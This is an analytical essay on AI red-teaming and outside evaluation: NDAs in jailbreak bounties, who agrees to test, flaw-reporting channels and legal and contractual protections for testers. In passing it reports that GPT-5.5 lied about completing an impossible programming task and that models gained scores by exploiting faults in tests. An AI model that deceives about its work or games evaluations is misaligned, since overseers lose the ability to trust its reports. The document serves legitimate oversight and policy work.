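When OpenAI announced its bounty for biological jailbreaks of GPT-5.5, one Hacker News user wrote that the work matched their interests but that "signing an NDA in this area is a lot to ask". Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote the comment as a sign that capable red-teamers may already be opting out. They also say many people who find jailbreaks publish them on X instead of accepting an NDA.

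Others in the discussion gave different reasons. One never joins bounties that require an NDA. Another thought they could probably find a jailbreak but did not want to put themselves on a list of dangerous people. Several found $25,000 too little, including one who had won far more from a cryptocurrency start-up for a similar challenge. That user thought serious bounty hunters would want either much more money or the right to publish, which is the trade-off in the participation model.

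The reward was also uncertain, because OpenAI would pay it in full only to the first person to succeed. A hypothetical tester with a 10% chance of being first could expect $2,500 on average, and the NDA would bind them whether they won or lost. OpenAI doubled the reward in July 2026, raising that tester's expected pay to $5,000, but kept the NDA. OpenAI (2025) had set the same condition, in the same words, for its first biological bounty a year earlier. The increase may attract people who objected to the pay, but it does little for an academic who needs to publish.

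These comments are weak evidence about how many people refuse. The commenters are anonymous and risk nothing by saying they would turn down an offer. Some critics may have been unqualified, or may have applied anyway. People who were happy with the terms had less reason to comment.

Security researchers outside AI can face the same choice between money and publication. In July 2025, a researcher posting on *Ask HN* as deep_thinker26 described finding a flaw that exposed users' private messages at a UK consumer company. The company offered €1,000 to sign an NDA that would prevent any public account, even after the repair. The researcher was inclined to refuse the money and publish once the flaw was fixed. An AI red-teamer asked to sign an NDA before testing begins has a harder choice, because refusing usually also means losing access to the unreleased model.

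### Fear of lawsuits among security researchers

The best numbers on what deters testers come from software security. In 2016 a working group convened by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published a survey of 414 security researchers. According to the summary in NTIA's *Vulnerability Disclosure Attitudes and Actions*, 60% cited the threat of legal action as a reason they might not work with a company to disclose a flaw.

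Asked what made them hesitate before reporting a flaw, 60% of respondents cited concern about being threatened with legal action. Yet 92% said they usually disclosed flaws in coordination with the company or a third party, while 4% usually went public and 4% usually told nobody. If the percentages cover the same respondents, at least 52% worried about legal action but usually reported flaws anyway. The working group concluded that fear of legal action was "not a barrier per se", though it could push researchers away from their usual practice. NTIA's *Improving Cybersecurity Through Enhanced Security Disclosure*, which announced the results, says that most researchers who notify companies still fear legal repercussions.

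This fits the participation model, in which people who fear a lawsuit may still take part if the risk is small or the benefits are large. The survey also supports treating credit and pay as separate benefits. About 53% of researchers expected at least an acknowledgement for reporting a flaw, while only 15% expected a bounty or other payment. Another 14% preferred to stay anonymous, so naming every tester by default would put some people off.

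The survey probably understates how many people stay away out of fear. The working group promoted it through the press, social media and personal networks, and expected most respondents to have dealt with disclosure before. Someone who had given up security research after a legal threat would have been unlikely to answer. Respondents were also deciding whether to report a flaw they had already found, not whether to sign a contract to look for one.

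### How companies choose testers

Anthropic invited 405 people to test a new defence against jailbreaks, mostly through a public announcement page. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), applicants described their experience of jailbreaking and answered open-ended questions. Anthropic had its own model, Claude 3 Opus, grade them on a five-point scale for effort, ethics and skill, and admitted the highest scorers. This let in people without contacts at the company. But a harsh critic of Anthropic could have received a low mark for ethics if the model misclassified hostility as bad intent, though there is no evidence that this happened.

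When OpenAI set up a standing network of red-teamers, it told applicants that even five hours a year would be valuable (OpenAI, 2023), which made it easier for people with other jobs to join. It then chose members for each project. For its biological bounties, OpenAI invites a vetted list of "trusted bio red-teamers" and considers other applicants, who must give their name and affiliation. An artist or academic who applies therefore cannot be anonymous to OpenAI, though they may be to the public, and people without an institution may look less qualified.

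To test ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI used a small group of specialists alongside its network. VentureBeat reports that 16 PhD security researchers had 40 hours to test the system. The network submitted 110 attacks, 16 of which exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds.

OpenAI acknowledged in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that its choice of testers had introduced biases. The testers typically had ties to English-speaking Western countries, which probably influenced how they interpreted risks and how they probed the model's politics and values. OpenAI also thought its recruitment favoured attention to risks that already concerned academics and AI companies. It has since recruited more widely, including for GPT-4o.

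These figures don't separate the company's choices from the testers' own. A group of testers may include few critics because critics refused to sign, because the company passed them over, or because they never heard of the programme. A right to publish would help only if critics had refused to sign.

### The same few evaluators

Organisations also have to decide whether to test, and few of them appear in the leading companies' release documents. In the system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI names five outside evaluators of the model's dangerous abilities: SecureBio, Irregular, Apollo Research, CAISI and UK AISI. SecureBio and Irregular also work for OpenAI's competitors.

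The participation model is one explanation for who agrees to test and who declines. An established firm can spread the cost of lawyers and secure computers over many contracts, and its staff earn a salary whether or not their findings are made public. A new university group would pay those costs for a single project it might never be able to publish.

Skill is at least as good an explanation as reputational cost for who ends up testing. Ahmad and colleagues expect testers to need more knowledge as models improve, just to judge how dangerous an answer is. Companies also have trouble telling which newcomers are competent. At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), OpenAI's Lama Ahmad said there was no clear framework for deciding which evaluators to trust, and in which areas. A company short of time will tend to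 go back to an evaluator it already knows.

Using the same evaluators has an advantage, because a firm that has tested many models can compare them. Irregular, for example, reported that GPT-5.5 solved seven of the firm's 11 long hacking challenges, while GPT-5.4 solved five. But an evaluator's mistakes affect all its clients, as Irregular's did in 2026.

The effect of repeat business on independence is less clear. An evaluator with four clients may be freer to criticise than one with a single client, because losing one would still leave it with three. But if companies talk to each other, a reputation for being difficult could lose it more than one contract. Chan told Axios that short tests and limited access result from evaluators' need to stay on good terms with companies. If he is right, this dependence limits what evaluators can find, even if they report everything they do find.

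### How selection can change the findings

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, examined six red-teaming exercises, five of them run by AI companies, and concluded that the choice of team can bias both the risks it investigates and what it finds. Crowdworkers with limited time concentrated on areas where harmful answers were easy to produce, so harder problems could go untested. Subject specialists had more time and chose different risks.

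Refusals could add to this bias. Academics who decline because of the NDA may be the most likely to write up an embarrassing flaw. People who distrust a company may look harder for failures in its safeguards, but they are also less likely to sign its contract. The remaining testers include a larger share of people who want to be invited again.

The effect of refusals depends on how many similar testers remain. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that only people from one minority would notice a certain kind of insult, and that each tester from that group has an independent 10% chance of finding it. With 30 such testers, the chance that at least one finds it is 96%, and it falls only to 79% if half decline. With four testers, the chance is 34%, and it falls to 19% if half decline. Refusals are therefore most damaging in the groups that a company already struggles to recruit.

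People from affected groups may decline to read abuse aimed at themselves, but many will volunteer. Kim and colleagues warned in their recruitment notice that their study might involve offensive content about participants' education, yet 117 people expressed interest, nearly six times as many as took part. The study excluded applicants with signs of trauma, which was a sensible protection but also removed people who might have recognised the most harmful answers. A commercial programme with an NDA might attract fewer volunteers than a university study did.

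There is also evidence that testers who depend on access still report bad news. Apollo Research found that GPT-5.5 lied about completing an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4, and OpenAI published the result. Apollo Research is now sending staff to work inside OpenAI, so an evaluator can report a serious fault and still be invited back. Readers cannot tell from published criticism whether evaluators softened other findings or chose not to investigate something.

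### Reasons to think refusals matter little

Testing programmes can attract plenty of people despite their terms. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) surveys past exercises, including at least one with 1,000 or more red-teamers, and Anthropic had enough applicants to admit only the highest-scoring ones. A company can replace the people who decline without weakening its findings if they resemble those who accept, but a large number of testers does not show that they do. For example, a thousand people who enjoy jailbreaking puzzles would not make up for the absence of a few virologists.

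Companies also need to turn some people away. Testing whether a model can help make a biological weapon gives participants practice in extracting dangerous information, so Ahmad and colleagues recommend strict access controls. Even Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who criticise the current NDAs, would check the identity of people who submit jailbreaks. Keeping would-be attackers out of such a programme is worth some loss of variety among testers. The case for turning people away is much weaker for tests of bias or video quality.

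Strict terms may improve the pool of testers by discouraging people who only want attention. Someone who hopes to post a spectacular jailbreak on launch day has little reason to sign an NDA. But an NDA also deters academics, who need to publish as part of their job, and does nothing to deter careless applicants who hope for easy money. One Hacker News user predicted that the GPT-5.5 bounty would mostly attract people submitting large amounts of AI-written junk.

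People who decline to test a model before its release can still test it afterward, so their findings may only be delayed. But they can find faults only in the public product, because independent researchers never see a version without safeguards, and a fault may hurt users before anyone outside the company finds it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also warn that researchers who are unhappy with the official channels may publish a dangerous flaw before the company can fix it.

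### Counting the people who decline

Nobody knows how large the effect is, because companies rarely count the people who decline. A system card may name the testers, but it leaves out those who read the contract and turned it down. The lack of evidence also makes reform harder. At the Stanford HAI workshop, Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council, a group that works on the law of security research, said that real examples of research abandoned out of fear would help the case for legal protection.

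An experiment could measure refusals directly. A university or government institute would list qualified people, including security researchers, biologists, artists and published critics of AI companies, and invite them to a real test of an unreleased model. It would offer each of three terms (a right to publish, an indemnity and public anonymity) to a random half of them, covering all eight combinations. The organisers would record who opened the invitation, who applied, who signed after reading the contract and who dropped out later.

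About 710 people would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in acceptance from 30% to 40% for any one term, at the usual 5% significance level. Because the terms vary independently, the same people could be used for all three comparisons. Those who declined would get a short questionnaire, which could reuse the 2016 security survey's question about reasons for hesitation. That question covered legal threats and lack of support from an employer or the research community. The company would see only totals, so nobody would have to worry about losing future invitations.

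To find out whether refusals change the findings, the organisers would then pay everyone, including those who had declined, to spend a day testing a model already on the market, with no NDA. Judges who did not know who had signed the original contract would grade the flaws. If the people who had declined found kinds of flaw that the others missed, companies would be losing information because of their contract terms. If both groups found similar flaws, the refusals would matter mainly to the people who missed the work.

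The main difficulty is finding enough specialists. There may not be 710 people in the world who can judge a model's advice on biological weapons, so several companies would have to pool their invitations over a few years. A survey could ask each specialist to choose between several hypothetical contracts. This would be cheaper and need fewer people, but some who reject an NDA in a survey might sign one to try a model that nobody else has seen.

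## Protections that labs could offer

Some people who now decline to test would accept a better contract. AI companies can change most of the terms that deter testers without waiting for a law, and a few already offer some of these changes. Each change reduces one or two of the harms testers face but does little about the rest; an indemnity, for instance, doesn't help an artist who is losing followers.

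### Narrower NDAs and a right to publish

Loosening the NDA reduces several costs, because a tester who cannot speak cannot answer critics, prove when they reported a flaw or explain a disputed conclusion. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's August 2026 essay has the most detailed proposals for people who find jailbreaks. Under these proposals, the full prompts and harmful answers would stay secret, but researchers could describe their work at a high level once the company had fixed the flaw or a reasonable disclosure period had passed. They could also notify government bodies and report a jailbreak to every developer whose models it affects.

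Such a clause could be short. This wording is invented:

> The tester will keep confidential any prompt or output that would help someone repeat an attack. Once the company fixes the flaw, or 90 days after the report if that is sooner, the tester may publicly describe the kind of flaw, its severity, the date of the report and the company's response. This agreement does not prevent the tester from reporting the flaw to a government body or to another developer whose models have the same flaw.

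The exception for governments would help testers whom whistleblower laws don't cover because they are not employees. It would only remove the threat of a contract claim, though, and the company could still stop inviting the tester.

For a product already on sale, the delay before testers can speak publicly can start on the day they report a flaw. For an unreleased model, it should start at launch, because otherwise the company might have to let testers discuss a model it has not announced. With a 30-day delay after a launch in early August, a tester who had reported a flaw in June could have told a journalist about that report in September.

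Even a general description can help an attacker, and some flaws may outlast any deadline. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute Google's view that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work. They argue that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. If Google is right about even some flaws, a fixed deadline would sometimes mean describing a flaw before it is fixed. Much of the conflict disappears if the deadline covers only what testers need for their reputations, which is that they found a serious flaw, when they reported it and whether the company acted. The attack method can stay secret for longer, or permanently if it concerns biological weapons.

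Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks already works without an NDA, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the company to open a similar channel for chemical and biological weapons. The main drawback for a company is embarrassment, since it could no longer announce that a model had withstood outside attack while keeping the successful attacks secret.

### An independent clearinghouse

Even under a better NDA, the company still decides how serious a flaw is. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask each developer to publish its criteria for a high-severity jailbreak, in enough detail that a biologist or security specialist could tell whether a submission meets them. Ideally, a researcher who disagreed with the grade could appeal to an independent expert. The company could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to include the case in published statistics, which would expose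 a company that habitually graded flaws too low.

They also want reporting programmes to run all year and cover many kinds of harm, instead of opening for a month or two for one product. They want developers to exchange data on jailbreaks routinely. The Frontier Model Forum has already brokered an agreement for this among its members, and under their proposal, the public would know how much the members use it.

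In the medium term, the proposal would give much of this work to an independent clearinghouse. Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak that works on three companies' released models. The researcher proves their identity to the clearinghouse, accepts the narrower kind of NDA and submits the jailbreak once. Outside specialists check whether the answers it produces are as dangerous as they look, and the clearinghouse grades the jailbreak on a scale that all the leading labs helped write. The clearinghouse tells the three companies and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and gives the companies a limited period to fix the flaw. It then helps the researcher publish with credit and pays a bounty from money the labs contribute. For each model, it also publishes how often people find jailbreaks, how severe they are and how long they take to fix.

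The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has handled reports of flaws in ordinary software since 1988. It arranges fixes among the affected companies and publishes advisories afterwards, so no single company can keep a flaw secret indefinitely.

Testers would gain public credit, a consistent grade and a record of the report outside the developer's control. Labs would pay for the bounties and lose control over figures that customers could use to compare them. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that labs would also hear about more flaws before they cause harm, and would suffer less from surprise disclosures.

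The clearinghouse would hold working jailbreaks for every leading model, which would make it an obvious target for thieves. Labs that pay for it and help write its grading scale could also push for lenient grades. The proposal covers only released models, so an evaluator who tests an unreleased checkpoint would still depend on their own contract.

### FLARE-AI

Some reporting infrastructure already exists. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) announced the release of FLARE-AI on July 1. The open-source website lets anyone report a flaw in any general-purpose AI system. Because an attack on one system often works on others, a responsible researcher might want to warn a dozen organisations, and Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre estimate that filling in all the forms could take a day or more.

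A person reporting a problem on FLARE-AI answers a few questions to classify it, then sees only the relevant fields. There are up to 30, of which six are compulsory. The site produces a standard report that other organisations' software can read, and preselects the developers, security bodies and databases that ought to receive it. The reporter makes the final choice and can also download the report and send it privately. If a flaw involves child sexual abuse material, the site directs the reporter to the authorities and does not accept the material, which lowers the risk of someone breaking the law by reporting a problem.

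Researchers can submit reports through VINCE, the system CERT/CC uses to coordinate software repairs. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* describes how CERT/CC specialists review a report and, if it warrants action, arrange disclosure with the affected developers and the firms that build on their models. They can also give the flaw a CVE number, the standard public identifier for a software vulnerability. A researcher could later cite that number as evidence that the flaw was real.

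*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a reporting system that permits anonymous reports. Its design is based on consultations with 49 experts from 32 organisations. The paper also compared 12 existing reporting systems and found that only three let reporters stay anonymous: Anthropic's channel on HackerOne, CERT/CC's form and the AI Incident Database. Nine allowed public disclosure, and eight coordinated with other organisations.

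At launch, however, FLARE-AI was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. It does not oblige a developer to reply, pay or refrain from suing. A tester who used it to report a finding covered by an NDA could breach their contract. It therefore mainly helps independent researchers, and contracted testers would need an exception in their NDAs to use it safely.

FLARE-AI carries out part of an older plan from *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a paper with 34 authors that Longpre and Appel (2025) summarised in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. The paper attributed unrepaired AI flaws to three obstacles: people were not in the habit of reporting them, there were few places to send reports, and outside evaluators had no legal protection. It called for standard reports, a safe harbor for good-faith research, and shared infrastructure to pass each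 report to everyone affected. Myers's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* described plans for a prototype website and discussions with partners about piloting a "Disclosure Coordination Center".

That centre closely resembles Barton-Cooper and Gleave's clearinghouse, but the two plans suit different testers. The 2025 paper covers every kind of flaw, so it would help a researcher who finds that a model gives women worse medical advice. Barton-Cooper and Gleave deal only with jailbreaks, but they say more about NDAs, grading and bounties, which matter more to someone who has already signed a contract.

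### Credit, anonymity and the version tested

A company could reduce the harm testers face from being associated with it by showing them the draft system card and then letting each choose whether to be named. Testers who choose at the start don't yet know what the model can do or how the company will describe it. Beside the names, the company could state what each person did and that none of them endorses the launch or the document. OpenAI's disclaimer for GPT-4 covered the company's deployment plans and policies, and one more sentence would have extended it to the system card.

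A company that offered testers anonymity would lose almost nothing except some of the credibility that their names give it. However, anonymity protects only people whose work is not public. It cannot protect an artist whose film appears in a showcase or a reviewer who appears in a launch video.

For reviewers and evaluators, proof of what they tested may be more useful. A company could give each tester a certificate that identifies the checkpoint, the dates of access and the safeguards in force. On launch day, the company would add whether it had released the same version and, if not, what kind of change it had made. Theo Browne could have used one to show whether the GPT-5 he praised was the one his followers disliked. The company would have to keep better records and admit to late changes. It would also have to define "the same", because a product includes filters and routers as well as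 a model.

The set-up of a test can affect the result as much as the model version does. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that UK AISI raised models' scores on a hacking test by up to 59% by letting them process ten times as much text. It also reports that METR's first calculation suggested GPT-5.4 could handle tasks that take a person about 13 hours, but the figure fell to about six when METR excluded successes gained by exploiting faults in the tests. An evaluator that publishes such conditions can later show that a surprising result was right for the system it tested. OpenAI asks evaluators to report the model, settings, tools and safeguards, subject to confidentiality, but does not promise to confirm these details itself.

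### Pay, indemnity and insurance

OpenAI already pays its assessors the same whatever they find, but that leaves other reasons to suspect bias. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) points out that an assessor may own shares in a company or later accept a job there.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends compulsory disclosure of financial relationships and a waiting period for people who move between AI companies and auditors. It also recommends standard terms of engagement, so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor. Standard terms would also help small testers, who would not have to negotiate alone against a company's lawyers. A company could also promise to pay in full if it ends a test early, so that a tester does not lose the rest of the fee over an unwelcome finding.

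A lab could indemnify testers against legal bills. To be useful, the indemnity would have to cover claims by outsiders as well as by the lab, and pay for lawyers as the case proceeds, since a freelancer could run out of money long before winning. It should exclude deliberate or reckless acts. The lab would probably want to cap the amount and have any firm that builds its own test network bear part of the loss. Otherwise the firm would have less reason to check that the network was closed.

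Whoever pays for a legal defence usually wants to control it. To settle a case quickly, a company paying for a tester's defence could agree to a statement that blames the tester and damages their reputation. The tester should be able to veto any admission made on their behalf.

The contract excerpts OpenAI published in 2025 do not show who pays if a claim is made. HackerOne's AI terms promise researchers support, but that support may not include money, and no indemnity can prevent a prosecution.

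Insurance pays out even if the AI company refuses to, but testers may struggle to buy it. Insurers have asked governments to rule on whether they can exclude AI risks from their policies. Brundage and colleagues, who are concerned with cover for AI companies, urge governments to decide quickly. A broad exclusion could also leave evaluators uninsured for the tests most likely to cause damage.

### Incidents, distress and removal

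After the 2026 hacking incidents, OpenAI promised a review that would cover scope, internet access, the conditions for stopping a test, and how the company and its testers notify each other of incidents. Better rules on these points would prevent some incidents and reveal others sooner.

OpenAI's list did not cover public statements, which largely determine who looks responsible. A contract could require each side to notify the other within 24 hours, set a deadline for a joint statement, and let the tester state the basic facts as soon as any client names it. When its clients described its mistake, Irregular either lacked that last protection or did not use it. The lab would give up the freedom to choose when to go public. A tester that had made a serious error would still, rightly, be blamed for it.

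A company can help protect testers from distress by offering a clear warning before anyone signs, paid time to recover, counselling that the company cannot monitor, and an NDA that lets testers talk to therapists and to each other. These measures cost little by the standards of AI companies, but the contract would have to extend them to people who work through vendors.

Testers also need protection against losing their place for raising a concern. At a 2024 workshop on outside evaluation described by Stanford HAI, Deb Raji, a researcher who has worked as an auditor, listed the lack of protection against retaliation among the barriers auditors face. A company must be able to suspend a tester immediately if it suspects a leak, but it could then give written reasons and let the tester reply to someone outside the team that ran the project. Until that person decided, the company would not tell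 anyone that the tester was untrustworthy. OpenAI gave Nathan Labenz no such chance to reply when it removed him from the GPT-4 red team.

An appeal cannot make a company invite someone back. A company that wants to punish a critic can decline to renew the contract without explaining why.

### What evaluation standards say about testers

Official guidance on evaluation mostly concerns whether results are correct. That helps testers a little, because careful records make a finding easier to defend, but the guidance barely covers what developers owe them.

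The narrowest guidance is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, which a group of governments published in July 2026. It covers automated tests but not red-teaming. It advises evaluators to keep full logs, record the model version and every setting, and check that the provider has not supplied a degraded copy, but it contains no protections for evaluators. OpenAI's playbook likewise has a good deal of advice on valid tests and none on liability or retaliation.

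Industry guidance puts more obligations on testers than on companies. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) says assessors must follow strict data-handling practices, honour confidentiality agreements and control access to what they see. It says developers can help by engaging constructively and providing appropriate access. It lists sustainable funding for assessors as work still to do.

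AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. According to Charnock and colleagues, one condition is enough technical access to assess whatever the evaluator has agreed to examine. They add that shared standards save both sides time in negotiating terms. An evaluator that insists on such access is less likely to put its name to a test it could not do properly. The evaluator would still need separate terms on who pays if someone sues.

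Brundage and colleagues pay more attention to the auditor's position. In their framework, a company may correct factual errors in a report but may not influence the conclusions. Auditors state the assumptions behind their findings, and the findings lapse when those assumptions no longer hold, so nobody could fairly blame an auditor for a version the company released months later. The framework also includes safe harbors for auditors who follow established good practice. It is still a proposal, and some of its authors work for evaluators that would benefit, including METR and Apollo Research.

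The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI offers the most direct protection. Companies that sign it agree to give some independent evaluators free access to released models, and not to retaliate against those evaluators, legally or technically, for testing or for publishing what they find. The evaluators must meet certain conditions, such as not deliberately disrupting the service or misusing people's data. A company may delay publication by no more than 30 business days, unless publishing would materially increase a large-scale risk.

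This provision is close to the right to publish that many testers lack, and its exception for dangerous findings is narrower than the vetoes in some current contracts. But it protects only evaluators whom the company has accepted for work on a released model, so a contractor with an early checkpoint, an artist or a reviewer cannot rely on it. Companies may also decline to sign the code, as Meta did in 2025.

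### The auditors that six US companies will hire

On December 3, 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire external auditors "to monitor model safety" by the end of the month, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The dates implement a September accord with the White House, which Mascellino (2026) described as voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

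The commitments that the White House published set deadlines for the companies but do not mention an auditor's right to publish, fees, liability or protection against dismissal, so any such protection will have to come from each auditor's contract. Each company will apparently choose and pay its own auditor, the arrangement that Koivula and Tlaie blame for the failure of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that overlooked fraud at its client Enron.

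The order of the deadlines is also awkward. The companies need minimum standards for their technical safety controls only by January 31, 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*), so an auditor could sign a contract a month before knowing what it will measure the company against. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, which at least lowers the risk of a rushed verdict.

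Evaluators usually have little bargaining power, but they have some now because six rich companies need auditors within four weeks and few organisations can do the work. A qualified firm could ask for a right to disclose redactions, an indemnity and written reasons for any dismissal. Small nonprofits have more to gain from asking, since a large consulting firm may already have the lawyers and insurance to do without these terms. The companies also aim to convene independent board committees by January 31 to review their compliance, and could let auditors complain to these committees about interference.

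### Goodwill, pooled funding and law

Most of these protections depend on companies' goodwill. A company can change a published policy at any time. A contract is binding until it ends, but a tester has to be willing to sue to enforce it, and few will sue a company whose next model they hope to test. Voluntary promises are therefore most reliable when outsiders can see whether the company has kept them. Anyone can check whether a system card includes a non-endorsement statement, for example, but outsiders can rarely tell why a company did not invite an evaluator back.

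Pooled funding would deal with that dependence more directly. Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund to which leading companies might contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. They calculated in 2025 that this would raise about $10 million to $50 million from each company, roughly what large US corporations pay for financial audits. The fund, run by an independent nonprofit, would select and pay the assessors. Assessors would have a protected channel for reporting interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions. Anyone working with a single company would move to another after a set period.

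Under this plan, a company could no longer end an assessor's income because it disliked a report. But it would still control access to its models and could stop contributing to the fund. The fund could also become a gatekeeper, since an assessor who fell out with it might lose every client at once. With rotation, assessors would lose some of the knowledge that comes from testing several generations of one company's models. The fund would not help artists, reviewers or most individual red-teamers.

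Only law can protect a tester from prosecution or stop a company from cancelling all outside scrutiny. In July 2026, Illinois enacted the first US law requiring third-party audits of leading AI developers, aimed at those with annual revenue above $500 million. Auditors are in a stronger position when the law requires audits than when a company invites them in, but the company can still replace one auditor with another. Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create a nonprofit, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of US public companies, to supervise AI auditors under government-approved standards. It could revoke the accreditation of careless auditors, which would also make it harder for a company to replace a strict auditor with a compliant one.

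Changing contracts is the quickest remedy for silence, misleading credit and disputes over model versions, because each company can change its own. A fund or a law would work better for retaliation and financial dependence, since a contract would require the company to restrain itself when it had the most reason not to.

| Cost to testers | Most useful protection | Availability in late 2026 | Remaining gap |
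|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | Narrower NDA; right to publish after a fixed delay | Anthropic's cyber jailbreak programme; EU code for some evaluators | Unreleased models and biological jailbreaks |
| Association with a launch | Choice of credit or anonymity; non-endorsement statement | OpenAI's disclaimer for GPT-4 testers | Readers may still assume approval; anonymous testers lose credit |
| Suspicion of bias | Pay that does not depend on results; disclosure of financial ties | OpenAI's terms for its assessors | Testers still want repeat contracts |
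| Backlash after launch | The company's confirmation of the version tested | Evaluators can report their set-up if their contracts allow it | Audiences' anger about AI in general |
| Blame for an incident | Agreed rules on notification and public statements | OpenAI promised a review in August 2026 | Conflicting demands from several clients |
| Legal risk | Indemnity, insurance and safe harbor | HackerOne's terms, where companies adopt them | Prosecution; claims above any cap |
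| Distress | Advance warning, paid recovery time and confidential counselling | Varies by employer, and often excludes vendors' staff | Little evidence on what works for red-teamers |
| Removal or retaliation | Appeal to someone outside the project; pooled funding | EU code for some evaluators; pooled funding is only a proposal | Companies can quietly stop inviting a critic |
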